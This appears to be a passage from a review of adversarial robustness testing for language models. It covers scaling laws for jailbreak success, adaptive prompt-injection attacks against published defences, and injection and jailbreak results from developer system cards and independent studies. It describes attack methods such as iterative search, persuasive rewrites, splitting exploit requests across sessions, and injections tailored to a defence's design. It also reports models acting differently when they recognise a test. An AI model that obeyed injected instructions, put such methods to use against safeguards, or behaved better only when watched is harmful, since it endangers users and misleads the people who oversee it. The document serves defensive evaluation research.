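Two other papers from 2026 question these predictions. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that success does not follow a power law with a fixed exponent. In Biroli's data, the exponent for the share of unbroken requests rose from about 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 between 100 and 1,000 tries. An exponent fitted to early tries would therefore underestimate later success. Biroli replaces the Beta distribution with one that has fewer extremely hard requests. On two Qwen models, the new distribution's predictions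 of the share of unbroken requests at up to 10,000 tries were typically within a factor of 1.2. The Beta distribution's predictions were off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and nearly 2 on the other.

Another group had reported that the attack success rate eventually rises faster and approaches 100% exponentially. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of test requests. Once the attacker has succeeded on all the easier requests, the average success rate depends on the single hardest one. The chance that all N attempts on that request fail is (1 − θ)^N, where θ is the chance that one attempt succeeds, so it falls exponentially as N grows.

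These predictions needed a lot of data. Biroli predicted the result of 10,000 tries from 30,000 replies per request, 300 to each of 100 random variations. Most of the experiments added noise to the numbers inside the model instead of changing the text, and all the language models were open, with at most 9 billion parameters. A human audit found that only 14% of the replies flagged by the main judge were harmful, although the new model also outperformed the Beta model with a stricter judge.

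Zhang and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They fitted a version of the Beta model to their own results for three language models with the self-checking defence, and the fitted model did not reproduce those results.

| Model | Measured after 100 tries | Fitted value for 100 tries | Predicted for 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.0% | 18.9% | 21.5% |
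| Gemma 2 9B | 15.0% | 9.3% | 14.4% |

The predictions for 1,000 tries are lower than the success rates already measured after 100, which is impossible. Zhang and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions about more than 100 tries. The result shows that the Beta model may not suit every combination of attack and defence. It does not refute Feng and colleagues' method, because Zhang and colleagues fitted the distribution differently and added a group of requests with no chance of failure. Feng and colleagues' formula also starts from the measured rate at n tries, so it always matches the measurement at that point.

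Extrapolating from a small test is difficult partly because the test provides little information about the hardest requests. A request with a 0.1% chance of failure per try will survive 100 tries about 90% of the time, so the test can barely distinguish it from a request that never fails. Yet 10,000 tries would almost certainly break it. Any prediction for 10,000 tries therefore depends heavily on the assumed distribution of failure rates. A prediction for ten times the tested number of tries may be useful where the method has worked on similar attacks, but it doesn't replace a test with that many tries.

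### Learning from failed attempts

All these models assume that the attacker's chance of success on a given request stays the same with each try, but an attacker who learns can improve it. Suppose an injection works only if it has three particular features, and each has a 1 in 20 chance of appearing in a random draw. An attacker who draws at random needs 20³ = 8,000 tries on average. An attacker who can recognise each useful feature and keep it while changing the rest needs only about 3 × 20 = 60.

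Tests of defences often leave out this kind of attacker and use a *static attack set*, a fixed list of texts that may have worked on earlier models. An *adaptive attack* adjusts its texts to the particular model or defence under test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks on twelve published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero.

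The attacks by Nasr and colleagues repeat the same four steps. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them by trying them on the defended system, selects the most promising and updates how it produces new ones. In the search version, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes eight candidates per round. A second model rates from 1 to 10 how close each came to success, and the program shows Gemini some of the earlier attempts with their scores and the target's responses. Nasr and colleagues note that the search would be little better than random if the only feedback were yes or no, because Gemini would see no sign of partial progress.

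Three other versions use the same loop. One trains the attacking model on its results, another uses the target model's gradients, and the third has people write the texts.

In the framework, an attacker may have access to the model's internals, to the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, or only to the text it returns. The attacker may also know how the defence works. For example, the search against filters received each filter's confidence score, and the trained attacker received the methods section of the paper describing the defence.

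MELON is a defence that runs the agent twice. On the second run, it replaces the user's request with an instruction to summarise the material, and it raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool call both times. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about this design and in 95% with it. With that information, the search produced injections that told the agent to ignore them if its task was to summarise.

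The most successful attack on each defence worked about 90% of the time or more against ten of the twelve. The exceptions were PIGuard, a filter, at 71%, and Data Sentinel, which hides a secret test in the prompt. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker made the model perform a different task with more than 80% accuracy. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

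### Two prompting defences

The contrast between static and adaptive testing is clearest for two defences that only change the prompt. Spotlighting marks outside material so that the model can recognise it as data and ignore any instructions in it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material. Against these defences, Nasr and colleagues report success rates as low as 1% for AgentDojo's static attacks and above 95% for the adaptive search.

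Their detailed results show how much this depends on the model. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the static template succeeded, then the share in which the search did. Meta-SecAlign, the version of Llama 3.3 70B trained against injections, is one of the twelve defences.

| Model | No prompting defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30%, then 100% | 28%, then 99% | 21%, then 95% |
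| Llama 3.3 70B | 35%, then 100% | 28%, then 99% | 25%, then 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 5%, then 96% | 1%, then 99% | 4%, then 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0%, then 75% | 0%, then 47% | 0%, then 69% |

The 1% comes from combining Spotlighting with Meta-SecAlign, which already resisted most static attacks on its own. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the static template's success rate by only two percentage points. On GPT-5 Mini, the template never worked even without a defence, so a defence that did nothing would get a perfect score in a static test on that model.

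GPT-5 Mini is also an exception to the 95% figure, since the search succeeded in 47% of scenarios with Spotlighting and 69% with Prompt Sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness, but the drop from 75% to 47% suggests that Spotlighting may have helped this model. The size of the effect is uncertain because they ran the search once on each of 80 scenarios and report that results vary considerably between runs.

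### The human competition

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition, separate from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000. It had 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. Participants wrote the injected text, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and revised their attempts.

The paper reports that participants defeated every challenge, but a challenge counted as defeated if anyone succeeded once. Successful submissions could still be rare, at 0.2% for GPT-5 Mini in one challenge with Prompt Sandwiching. For a few combinations of model and defence, the tables give 0.0%, which may be rounded.

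People and the search both attacked 29 of the scenarios. People collectively broke all 29 and the search broke 69%, but this compares many people with a single search run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

### Whether large budgets overstate the risk

An attack that succeeds with unlimited time and computing power may be too expensive for most criminals. A defence that makes an attack cost thousands of dollars could therefore be worth having, even if it fails a test with no budget limit.

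Nasr and colleagues answer that they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers normally assume that an attacker knows the system's design and has plenty of computing power. Nasr and colleagues accept defences that rely on attacks needing a lot of computing, as encryption does, but only if breaking them would take more than current technology can provide. A defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors doesn't qualify.

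This is a reasonable standard for claims that a defence solves the problem, but many defences are offered only as ways to reduce risk. For those, the number of queries an attack needs matters, and judging by the paper's own figures, it seems to have often been low. The median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the prompting defences barely raised the median, from 13 with no defence to 14 with either one. The medians leave out scenarios in which the search had not succeeded after 800 queries.

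The attacker's access to feedback is a stronger reason for caution. The search had access to the target's response to each attempt, as did the participants in the Arena. Most real attackers lack this access. The search results therefore show that working texts exist and that a well-informed attacker can find them quickly, but not how often an attack prepared in advance would work on an unfamiliar target.

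### Adaptive tests of later defences

Some later defences have done better. *SecOPD* (2026) presents a method for training models to resist injections and compares it with Meta-SecAlign. The strongest attacker in the comparison is PISmith (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a language model trained to write injections against a particular defence. The table gives the share of test examples on which each attack succeeded.

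| Defence | Static attacks | Basic adaptive attack | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 5.5% | 94.0% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 0.2% | 9.0% |

The researchers trained a separate attacker against SecOPD, so its 9.0% does not come from reusing attacks written for another model. But a trained attacker can also fail because its training went badly. Yin and colleagues found that ordinary training often stalls against strong defences because the attacker has few successes to learn from. They designed PISmith to reduce this problem, but a different attacker might still do better against SecOPD.

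The basic adaptive attack did worse against Meta-SecAlign than the static texts did, so an adaptive attack is not necessarily stronger than a static one. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections for each defence, sometimes had the same result. Its rules require the search to produce a new text, even when an old one would work. A real attacker could use whichever text, old or new, worked better on each target.

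Other defences, such as Progent, check each tool call against fixed rules before it takes effect, so they do not rely on the model to recognise an attack. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. It reduced the average success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack, written with knowledge of the defence, succeeded 2.6% of the time. The adaptive attack was a single hand-written template, so its low success rate is weak evidence that Progent would withstand an attacker who searches.

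Narisetty and colleagues also point out that most of the evidence for similar systems, including CaMeL, comes from static benchmarks. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out because it plans the agent's actions before reading outside material. In most of their scenarios, an injection could not have changed that plan and was certain to fail. They suggest testing such defences on tasks where the agent's next step depends on what it reads. These defences also make such tasks the hardest to do.

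*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups against an attacker that changed its strategy over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets hidden in the model's instructions. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. A filter outside the model, written in ordinary program code, checked each reply before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This result may not extend to agents, because checking a reply for a secret is easier than deciding whether a tool call serves the user.

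An adaptive attack also becomes static once someone saves its texts and reuses them on other models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that saved attacks from the Arena now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers therefore built a new attacker, a group of agents working in teams and sharing notes and their best attempts. In 100 scenarios, it had to get a model to call a specified tool unrelated to the user's request.

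This attacker still found working injections against the most robust models in the study. When Kurakin and colleagues made the attacker more capable, its attacks succeeded more often against every target model. The Gemini models ran without their usual external protections, and most of the requested actions were harmless, so a model usually could not resist an injection by recognising a dangerous action. The results therefore measure whether a model obeys text that it should treat as data, and are weaker evidence of how often a protected product would cause harm.

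## What release tests of frontier models covered in 2026

Developers run many of these attacks on their own models before release and publish the results in a *system card*, a long report on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers jailbreaks, long conversations and injections. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1, the public version, has *classifiers*, separate programs that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity or pass them to an older model. Mythos 5.1 has looser restrictions and is for vetted users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced their successors on November 9. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviews the new system card, which again has sections on harmful requests and injections.

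### Harmful requests in one message and over a conversation

The simplest test in the September card has no attacker. Anthropic sends the model plainly harmful requests in seven languages, covering 16 policy areas, and measures the share of replies that do not help with the harm.

| Model | Through the API, no system prompt | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
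| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | Not available there |

Without a system prompt, the new model gave a harmful reply to 5.3% of the requests, the worst score of the models compared; the figure for Mythos 5 was 2.9%. On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, the system prompt contains safety instructions, and the new model's rate fell to 0.5%, practically tied for the best. It refused only 0.34% of harmless requests there, so it did not achieve the lower rate by refusing everything.

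Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 comes from questions about illegal drugs. In one case the model declined to name a dose for injection but then described in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic grades such replies strictly in order to see more kinds of failure, so some of the 5.3% may be advice a health worker would approve of.

In the multi-turn tests, Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays that user. A conversation passes if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 overall, but worse on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism.

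The multi-turn results may differ from the single-turn results partly because the multi-turn tests are less precise. The single-turn rates have margins of error below one percentage point. On election integrity, one of the multi-turn areas, Mythos 5.1 passed 90% of conversations and Mythos 5 passed 93%, each with a margin of 5 points. Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, passed 88% on the same test without a system prompt. A two-point drop, like the one in the single-turn test, would be too small to detect here.

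The simulated user also follows a written plan, which makes it a fairly weak attacker. A trained attacker like the one in *SEMA-Auto* would be a harder test. Anthropic's pass rates are therefore better evidence of how a model handles persistent but ordinary misuse than of how it handles someone who searches for a weakness.

Anthropic's reviewers also read the transcripts and found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes abandoned a limit it had already set. It also seemed somewhat easier to persuade than Mythos 5 when the user gave a respectable-sounding reason, such as an academic exercise.

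In the cybersecurity tests, the attackers did search for prompts that worked. One automated attacker could call the model 400 times, learned when a classifier had blocked it, and could rewind the conversation to try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted it about as well as Fable 5 had. A contractor, Trajectory Labs, worked for about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, however, its testers split the task into innocent-looking requests and used a weaker model to supply the missing parts. This is the session splitting that Li and colleagues describe, and no single request broke Anthropic's rules. Anthropic argues that weaker models could have produced comparable material, so whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the protected property applies to each reply or to the finished exploit.

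Results also vary with the tools a model has. When Anthropic gave its models malicious tasks in Claude Code, its coding agent, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% and Opus 5 refused 83.6%. When the models controlled a computer, Mythos 5.1 refused 85.7% of malicious tasks and Opus 5 refused 93.8%.

### Injections by setting and attacker

The card reports several tests of indirect prompt injection. The table shows how often the attacks in each test succeeded against Fable 5.1 without the additional filters Anthropic uses against injections.

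| Test | Source of the attacks | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 1,804 saved attacks from public competitions | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 attempts |
| Computer use | Attacker trained on the test scenarios | 0.07% | 2 of 14 after 200 attempts |
| Browser | Attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 after 10 attempts |
| Coding, older attacker | Attacker trained on the test scenarios | 9.26% | 31 of 40 after 200 attempts |
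| Coding, newer attacker | The same, with longer and more varied training | 56.87% | 38 of 40 after 200 attempts |

The per-attempt rates differ by a factor of about 800, but the attackers differ too, so this doesn't show that coding is the most dangerous setting. In the Gray Swan benchmark, which draws on competitions such as the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, computer use was the most vulnerable setting, with a success rate of 4.1% after 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding and zero for other tools.

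Changing the attacker can also change which model looks safest. Both coding attackers come from Gray Swan, which trained the older one against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new ones. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before acting. The last column gives the share with *probes* added, which are filters that check tool results for injected instructions.

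| Model | Older attacker | Newer attacker | Newer attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 looked much safer than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but much less safe against the newer one. A developer who saw only the older attacker's results might have thought that injections in coding were a minor problem for Opus 5.

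The probes cut the number of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters. But the newer attacker still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without probes. The probes would therefore help a great deal against someone who gets one try but very little against someone who gets 200. Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically strong, because the attacker trained on the test scenarios and real attackers rarely get so many attempts without being noticed.

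In the browser test, no attack succeeded when Anthropic switched on its strongest safeguards, which combine the probes with a check on each tool call. However, the attacks came from tests on Opus 4.7, and nobody had adapted them to these safeguards. Tests with unadapted attacks can be misleading, as the Spotlighting results showed.

#### Which model answered

Much of Fable 5.1's coding result reflects Claude Opus 4.8, which answered instead when Fable 5.1's classifier detected possible cybersecurity content. Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses with the older attacker and about 64% with the newer one, and every successful coding attack was on a request that it answered. With the newer attacker, this implies that attacks succeeded on about 89% of the requests Opus 4.8 handled, while Fable 5.1 resisted all 2,826 that it answered itself.

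Fable 5.1 might not have resisted the attacks that the classifier sent to Opus 4.8. Because the classifier selects which requests to send there, the attacks that reached Fable 5.1 may have been weaker or of a different kind. A fair test of Fable 5.1 would send it all the attacks with the classifier off. The combined figure is still the relevant one for users, because the product they use also switches between the models.

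The browser test shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Opus 4.8 handled 11% of attempts but accounted for 20 of the 29 successes. The switch made no visible difference on the Gray Swan benchmark, but there were only five successes to compare in 7,124 attempts.

#### Earlier models

Earlier models were much easier to attack in some settings. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that single attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time in computer use. In browsers, the figure was 80.41% without safeguards and 7.43% with them. The browser percentages match 119 and 11 of 148 scenarios, so they probably count scenarios rather than attempts and aren't directly comparable with the 17.8%. The corresponding figures for Mythos Preview were 0.43% in computer use and one of 148 browser scenarios without safeguards.

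### An independent study of jailbreaks

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models from outside, using only the text they returned. The study has 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and four kinds of attack:

- TAP has a language model write several versions of a request, keep the promising ones and develop them further, for up to three rounds.
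- PAIR, the rewriting attack that Boreiko and colleagues also tested, gets up to 12 rounds of revision.
- PAP rewrites the request once, using persuasion such as an appeal to authority, and gets no feedback.
- H4RM3L applies fixed changes, such as encoding the request or splitting it up.

During an attack, a fast scorer flags apparent successes. Five models from five developers then judge the flagged replies, and a reply counts as a jailbreak if at least four of them classify it as harmful.

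| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR (incomplete) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| H4RM3L | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

The percentages are per attempt. Each request gets one TAP attempt, which is a whole search, and one PAP attempt, which is a single rewritten prompt. Fixed encodings hardly ever worked in nearly 47,000 attempts on each of two models. On Fable 5.1, PAP's single persuasive rewrite worked almost as often as a TAP search.

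Franco used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the apparent decline from Fable 5. Franco argues that a better attacker should help all the attacks about equally, so it would not explain why the gap is much larger for PAP. But TAP has several chances to improve a weak rewrite and PAP has none, so the quality of the attacker's writing may matter more for PAP. Franco accepts that the size of the gap is uncertain and that rerunning Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle it. The decline itself is more believable than its size, since Anthropic's reviewers also noticed that the new model was easier to persuade.

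The scorer used during TAP also changed. The judges confirmed 59.9% of the replies it had flagged for Fable 5 and 93.8% of those for Fable 5.1. Its scores help determine when a search stops, so some searches against Fable 5 may have ended on a reply the judges later rejected, when another round would have succeeded. This could make Fable 5 look safer than it is.

Franco also calculates success rates after leaving out empty replies. Fable 5 returned some text on only 56.1% of attempts across TAP and PAP, compared with 76.4% for Fable 5.1 and 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts with a reply, TAP's success rates move closer together, at 9.7%, 12.1% and 10.1% respectively, while PAP's still differ widely, at 0.7%, 9.5% and 3.1%. Franco concludes that the models differ mainly in how they respond to persuasion. That reasonably describes what happens once a model answers, but the rates cover a different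 set of requests for each model, and an empty reply does prevent harm.

Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20% of the flagged replies, while the other four judges confirmed between 58% and 67%. Fable 5 was the most robust model under every voting rule. The least robust model was Fable 5.1 when at least three judges had to agree, and Opus 4.8 when one or two were enough.

Attack success also varied widely by topic, which an average doesn't show. Across TAP and PAP, 45.6% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded on psychological manipulation, but none succeeded on phishing and ransomware, compared with 26.7% against Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1's classifiers target cybersecurity, which may explain part of its advantage on phishing and ransomware.

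Anthropic's statement that it found no "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1 is compatible with Franco's 1,282 confirmed successes because they count different things. Anthropic's term refers to a method that is easy to find and use, works on many tasks and gives an attacker substantial new abilities in cybersecurity. Franco counts any harmful reply that passes the vote. A similar disagreement arose after the launch of Fable 5, when a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

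### Reading one card against another

A model's result on a test of the same name can change between cards. The Decoder reported from the Opus 5 card that the Gray Swan attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5, but the September card gives 4.8% and 6.5%. Between the two cards, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and outside testers now had to leave the blocking classifiers on. On the new version, Opus 5's rate is nearly five times Fable 5.1's 1.0%, but comparing that 1.0% with Opus 5's earlier 2.0% would make the difference look only twofold.

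Opus 5's browser results changed too. The Decoder reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. In the September card, attacks succeeded in 7 of 110 scenarios without safeguards and in none with them. Gray Swan also discovered that Claude 5 models listed as "without thinking" in some older results had been able to reason.

For GPT-5.2, an older model, OpenAI instead applied known jailbreak techniques to harmful requests, and its card reports the share of replies that were *not* unsafe. OpenAI first removed examples on which all its models had been consistently safe, which can lower a model's score. If a model fails on 20 of 1,000 requests, it scores 98%, but if 800 requests that are easy for every model are removed, the same 20 failures give a score of 90%. OpenAI also attributed some of the errors in this test to its grader.

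According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol was considerably easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra, and the improvement also holds when an attack takes many steps. The company bases this on offline tests and on attempts by its own testers and outside ones to break the newer model. Readers can't tell from this comparison how often attacks succeed. OpenAI also repaired weaknesses as testers found them, so the final result is better evidence about known attacks than about new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a related point about its alignment tests, where observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

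Developers also differ in how much they publish. VentureBeat compared three of them around the time of GPT-5.2 and found that Anthropic was the only one to give injection results for 1 to 200 attempts, and the only one to give them with safeguards both on and off. The same article cites a test of GPT-5.2 by an outside company, Promptfoo, in which jailbreak success rose from 4.3% at baseline to 78.5% in multi-turn scenarios. As with the other multi-turn comparisons, some of that rise may come from extra attempts.

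The comparison between developers in the September card has a similar weakness. Gray Swan's attack success rates after 15 attempts were 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest. Claude models ran without injection filters, while the others ran as their developers offer them to the public, with any protections included. This difference could only make the other models look better. But some Claude requests went to an older model, and all the attacks came from a fixed set, so the large gap might narrow or widen against attackers who adapt to each model.

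A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Anthropic found signs in 43% of its Mythos 5.2 audit transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The transcripts are from a general audit of the model's behaviour, and the percentages do not show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. If it behaves better, tests with simulated users and planted emails will make it look safer than it is.

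### Families that the tests leave out

| Document | Perturbations it describes | What the results count |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | Harmful requests in seven languages, jailbreaks in cybersecurity, multi-turn conversations, injections | Harmless replies, conversations without a failure, successful attempts, scenarios with a success |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | Known jailbreak techniques, known injections | Replies that are not unsafe (jailbreaks) |
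| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Jailbreaks, including over longer sequences of steps | Improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Franco | Jailbreaks by search, persuasion and encoding | Attempts that at least four of five judges confirmed |

The Fable 5.1 card runs to more than 200 pages and reports results on dozens of benchmarks, but its contents list has no section on paraphrase or prompt format. Franco rewords requests, but only to get past a refusal. The closest thing to a meaning-preserving change is the use of seven languages in Anthropic's test of harmful requests. The main table combines the languages into one rate, so it cannot show whether the model refuses a request in English but grants it in Hindi.

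Leaving these families out makes some sense in a document about dangerous behaviour, since a wrong answer to a reworded science question rarely harms anyone. The omission matters more for the capability scores in the same card, such as Anthropic's results on health questions, because a patient may phrase a question quite differently from the benchmark. Outside studies could supply the missing tests, but they lag behind the releases. The newest Claude model in Brittlebench's main tests is Opus 4.5.

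## How to sample across the perturbation families

To fill the gaps in these reports, a developer would have to decide which families to test, how many tries to give each one, and how to report the results together. The table compares the five families as researchers have usually tested them.

| | Natural-looking jailbreaks | Paraphrase and typing errors | Prompt format | Injected instructions | Escalation |
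|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The text of a harmful request | The wording or spelling of a question | Layout, separators, order of options | One passage of outside data | Every message the user sends |
| Who controls it | A hostile user | An ordinary user | The developer or tester | A third party | A hostile user |
| What must stay true | The model refuses | The answer is correct | The answer is correct | The agent obeys only the user | The model follows its policy in every turn |
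| How testers check validity | Perplexity threshold | Model judge, sometimes people | Mostly by construction | The text is in an allowed place and the agent could do the harmful task | The conversation still pursues the original request |
| What limits the attacker | The threshold and the number of tries | No attacker, only a number of rewordings | No attacker, only a list of formats | Place, length, information and number of tries | Turns, retries and restarts |
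| Who judges | A model | An answer key | An answer key, read by a program or a model | A program that checks tool calls, sometimes with a model | One or more models |

In every family, the tester starts with a case with a known correct outcome, changes part of the input within stated limits, and has a judge check the result. The hardest part of paraphrase and format tests is making valid changes, while the results of jailbreak and injection tests depend more on the attacker's limits and the judge.

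Skipping the validity check can reverse a comparison between models. *DecisionRobust* (2026) reports the share of test items on which at least one attack changed a model's decision, before and after a review of whether the edits kept the meaning. On MMLU questions, the model Bosun looked the most robust of six before the review because it had the lowest rate, 71.9%. After the review, its rate of 62.5% was the second highest, because most of the other models' rates had fallen much further.

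*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to train agents against injections, points out that refusing is enough to pass a jailbreak test but not an injection test. The user's own request is legitimate, so an agent that stops whenever an email looks suspicious prevents the attack but leaves the user's work undone. An injection test therefore also needs to measure how often the agent finishes the user's task while under attack.

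### Whether one family predicts another

How well a result in one perturbation family predicts results in another depends on how strongly the model's failures in the two families correlate. If failures in all the families always occurred together, a tester could run the easiest family and skip the rest.

Suppose a model fails 10% of tasks in each of two families, and the correlation between these failures is 0.4. For a failure rate p and a correlation r, the chance of failing a task in the second family is p + r(1 − p) if the model failed it in the first, and p(1 − r) if it passed. Here, a failure in the first family raises the chance of failure in the second from 10% to 46%, while a pass lowers it only to 6%.

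Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, measured correlations of this general kind for agents. They changed one of four parts of the input: the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier, or the tool descriptions. In each part they removed needed information, added irrelevant information or introduced an error, which gave 12 families. They applied these to 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. A separate model checked that only the intended part had changed, that the goal was the same, and that the task could still be solved and would run.

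The correlations between pairs of families ranged from 0.13 to 0.66, and the 95% interval excluded zero for 58 of the 66 pairs. The average correlation was 0.45 for pairs that changed the same part of the input, 0.37 for pairs that shared only the type of change, and 0.39 for pairs that shared neither. Xu and colleagues conclude that sensitivity depends more on where a change occurs than on what kind it is, but the differences between these averages are small and their intervals extend to about zero.

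The correlations may also overstate what the families have in common, because Xu and colleagues ran each version of a task only once. Suppose the perturbations have no effect, and a model always solves one task but solves another only half the time. The model will fail the harder task in several families and the easier one in none, so the families will appear to be correlated. The researchers adjusted for the score on the unchanged task, but a single run is a poor measure of difficulty.

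Robustness also did not carry over between the two benchmarks. Kimi-K3 had the smallest loss of the ten models on one, at 2.5% of its score, but lost 28.1% on the other, where five models lost less. The most damaging perturbation family also depends on the model. Romanou and colleagues tested three additional small models and found that added context moderately lowered Mistral's scores, had little effect on Phi-4-mini's and slightly raised Gemma's.

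Another way to look for a connection between families is to train a model against one and test it on another. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) did this in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* with small models that score texts, including rerankers, which order search results, and reward models, which rate responses. One attack edits the characters and words of a bad text until it outscores a good one. Another inserts an unrelated sentence and succeeds if the score rises. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

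| Model | Training | Character and word edits | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | No attacks | 94.2% | 21.1% |
| Reranker | Edits | 75.6% | 23.0% |
| Reranker | Insertions | 96.2% | 0.2% |
| Reranker | Several kinds together | 80.8% | 0.3% |
| Reward model | No attacks | 93.3% | 2.33% |
| Reward model | Edits | 67.0% | 1.79% |
| Reward model | Insertions | 85.0% | 0.03% |
| Reward model | Several kinds together | 62.7% | 0.03% |

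Training the reranker against one attack gave no protection against the other and may have made the reranker slightly more vulnerable to it. Maloyan notes the same risk in a review of earlier work. Training the reward model against either attack gave some protection against the other. The inserted sentences contained no instructions, so these results are only indirect evidence about injections against agents.

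Robustness seems to transfer better between similar attacks. *destroR* (2025) tested Bengali-language models with five attacks meant to preserve a text's meaning. Training against one attack also reduced the success of others, and the models ranked similarly under every attack. But a matched comparison with models that had no such training was unfinished, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

Results differ most between single-prompt jailbreaks and escalation. In tests by Pratap and colleagues, the four models that refused every single-prompt jailbreak complied in 5.0% to 75.7% of four-turn conversations, even with a monitoring program switched on.

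None of these studies tests the same models on all five families. The evidence suggests that results on related families are often moderately correlated, but that a good result on one family is weak evidence about a family with a different protected property or kind of attacker.

### Thousands of attacks, few methods

A large test within one family can also cover less than its size suggests. He and colleagues compared two programs that learn to write injections, RL-Hammer and PISmith (the trained attacker in the *SecOPD* comparison). Both attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

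The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods that were in neither copy's training data. They repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and with a second training method, in which the model imitates correct behaviour. The table shows how many of 40 new tasks the most successful of the three methods hijacked.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
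|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |

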